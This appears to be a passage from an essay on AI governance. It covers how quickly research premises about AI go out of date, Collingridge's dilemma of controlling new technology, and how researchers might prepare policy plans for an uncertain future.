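Iacono (2026) gives the clearest classification in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*. He audited 40 studies and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. He chose the studies by hand with help from an AI system, and despite his title he does not estimate a rate of decay. But he usefully distinguishes the age of a model from the lasting value of a claim about it. It stays true that GPT-4o answered 68% of some questions correctly in September 2024, whereas the general claim that "large language models achieve 68%" may soon be false. Dafoe's remark about narrow AI aged in the same way, since it was wrong only as a premise about the following years.

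Iacono expects claims about AI's current abilities to age fastest and findings about people and institutions to last longer. Brundage had made a similar suggestion to 80,000 Hours on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2. He distinguished how capable AI is from lasting features of the technology, such as how easily people can copy a trained system and how much faster than a person it can work. He also thought managing computing power might help against both near-term and long-term dangers.

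The table supports their view of capability claims, since Dafoe's premise about narrow systems failed sooner than any other. Descriptions of who develops AI and how they behave held up longer. Crootof's account of openness lasted 41 months and the survey of projects lasted 49. The survey would still be a poor guide for drafting an agreement today, because it omits most of the later leaders.

Descriptions of AI threats show no clear pattern in how quickly they go out of date. OpenAI's fear of misuse was tested after 9 months, and the case for safe language agents after 16. Bostrom's description of an AI agent seemed obsolete after almost nine years and then became relevant again. These descriptions usually contain several claims, and new technology may refute one while making another more likely, so it is risky to discard a whole description when one part fails.

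Lawmakers draft legal categories to last for decades, but the idea of a single intended purpose failed after 19 months. It still works reasonably well for specialised products such as hiring software. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a multi-round survey of experts, found no strong agreement on whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would prove future-proof. One respondent thought the Act's definitions too broad and ambiguous, while others welcomed the breadth as flexibility.

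Lawmakers can also plan for revision. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), the main regulatory frameworks include ways to adapt, but do not specify what information should trigger a change. The paper defends this vagueness because nobody can list every relevant development in advance. But without specified triggers, officials who would rather not act can always wait for more information.

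Analytical methods seem to last better, although the table is only a weak test of this. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about what attackers already have, and whether a fix exists, still applied to a hacking model in 2026. Counting operations is still a way to measure a training run, even though better algorithms have made fixed legal thresholds less useful. Hwang's point about chips and Brundage and colleagues' point about unverified claims both remained valid, and neither depended on a particular AI design.

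Trained people may stay useful longest, since they can change their minds, but the table leaves them out because they have no publication date. Several researchers from 2020 now do important work at METR, the British institute and the leading companies, which is some evidence that skills outlast papers. However, people who learned a subject from mistaken papers can also keep the mistakes.

### Collingridge's dilemma

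This problem of timing long predates language models. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it, but that by the time the harms are clear, change is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee its effects on air quality or how people live.

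Change becomes difficult because other things come to depend on the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason: groups who benefit from the technology resist controls. Such groups formed quickly around language models, and they include the AI executives and investors who now pay for political campaigns. Legal institutions also tend to change more slowly than technology, which lawyers call the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to AI, since many risks of generative models became apparent only after wide deployment.

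Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily, rather than rely on better forecasts, which he did not think could solve the problem. Keeping a model on a company's servers fits this advice well, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models in June 2026.

Croy's main objection is that such flexibility costs money. Deciding how much to spend on it requires an estimate of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, and Collingridge had ruled out such forecasts. Nobody in 1908 could have set a sensible budget for monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew that it would matter.

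Croy thought that knowledge of a technology's effects usually comes in degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars. When people know very little, he recommended pursuing several different options, including some that are easy to reverse. Partial knowledge describes the case of language models better than complete ignorance does. OpenAI foresaw the kinds of misuse in 2019 but not their timing or scale, and some national governments saw the flaw in the AI Act a year before ChatGPT.

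### What should researchers do about it?

In his 2024 review of the GPT-2 release, Clark recommends campaigning for a couple of ideas that are "robustly good in all futures". He thought his colleagues too often designed policies for one imagined future, with a confident account of its dangers. His example is government monitoring of AI, which OpenAI had proposed in its GPT-2 announcement and was as useful in 2026 as in 2019.

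Clark also worried about giving governments too much power, because he thought they rarely give it back. He had therefore come to doubt proposals to license AI development, hinder large open models, or halt development worldwide. Anthropic, which he co-founded, had an obvious interest in how strict the rules would be, but he acknowledged that strong regulation might be necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected.

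Recent events do not support his view of government power very well. President Trump revoked Biden's order within fifteen months, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. A more serious problem is that ideas acceptable in every future tend to be mild. A government can learn from measurements that a model is dangerous, but somebody still needs the authority to restrict it, and legislators may not be able to create that authority quickly at that point.

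Dafoe gave a different answer in a September 2020 essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. He thought people overrated the written results of research. By his estimate, perhaps 80% of its value came from other things, such as researchers' growing competence, their reputation and contacts, and the training of newcomers. On this view, a paper whose premise fails after six months may still have been worth writing.

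Dafoe illustrated this with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate an arms race. But the attempt to place the bomb under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details that no early plan could have contained, including Soviet and American bargaining, public opinion and the negotiators' personalities. Dafoe predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail". Working on such a plan could still prepare people to write a better one later.

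Dafoe also thought three views of AI were all worth studying. Some researchers pictured a single superintelligent agent, others a mixture of many AI systems, and others a general-purpose technology like electricity. GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* used the same reasoning to justify a "diverse portfolio of expertise". The return of Bostrom's premise supports Dafoe, because a field that had dropped the single-agent view in 2023 would have had to recover it three years later.

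This argument's weakness is that it is very hard to refute, because it counts a correct paper as successful research and a wrong one as useful training. Nobody has measured the 80%, and Dafoe directed a research centre that depended on grants for this kind of work. The members of a field can also be well connected and still share a mistake. Many readers of Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms concluded that they should do technical research, and more training in the same circle would not have corrected that.

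Other people made specific bets, some of which succeeded. Dan H, who in 2022 turned from technical work to public writing about AI risk, described several of his in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*. He ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk and concluded that he could not rely on a crowd to do the writing. He used some of the entries in a longer overview, which he was preparing as public interest grew. He judged that another paper, meant for AI researchers, had come out about a year too early. Hwang's early bet on chips research also succeeded, and it cost little compared with founding an institute.

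People can easily remember the bets that succeeded and forget the others. One participant in the same discussion pointed out that people could have prepared for many possible worlds that never came about. Even so, a bet that is unlikely to succeed can be worthwhile if it takes few resources and the potential benefit is large. A specific bet also has an advantage over general expertise because other people can see when the bet has failed.

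The remaining view is that detailed preparation is mostly wasted. Another participant argued that before ChatGPT nobody knew which policies to request or which objections to answer, so a plan would have gone out of date "every couple of years". Four of the table's eleven premises met their test in under two years, which gives this view some support.

The waste from plans going out of date depends on how much each plan costs. Suppose a plan stays usable for two years, and a political opening is equally likely in any of the next ten. A plan written now has a one-in-five chance of being usable when the opening comes, and covering the whole decade takes five plans. Producing them would be a poor use of a large institute, but two lawyers could revise a draft bill every other year at modest expense. The revisions would also cost less than the first version, because much of a bill (who reports to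 whom, what inspectors may see, what the penalties are) does not depend on how the latest model works.

An outdated plan may still save time. The French draft of the AI Act from May 2022 did not suit ChatGPT, but it put general-purpose AI on the negotiators' agenda. By the time ChatGPT appeared, they had spent six months discussing who should bear the duties.
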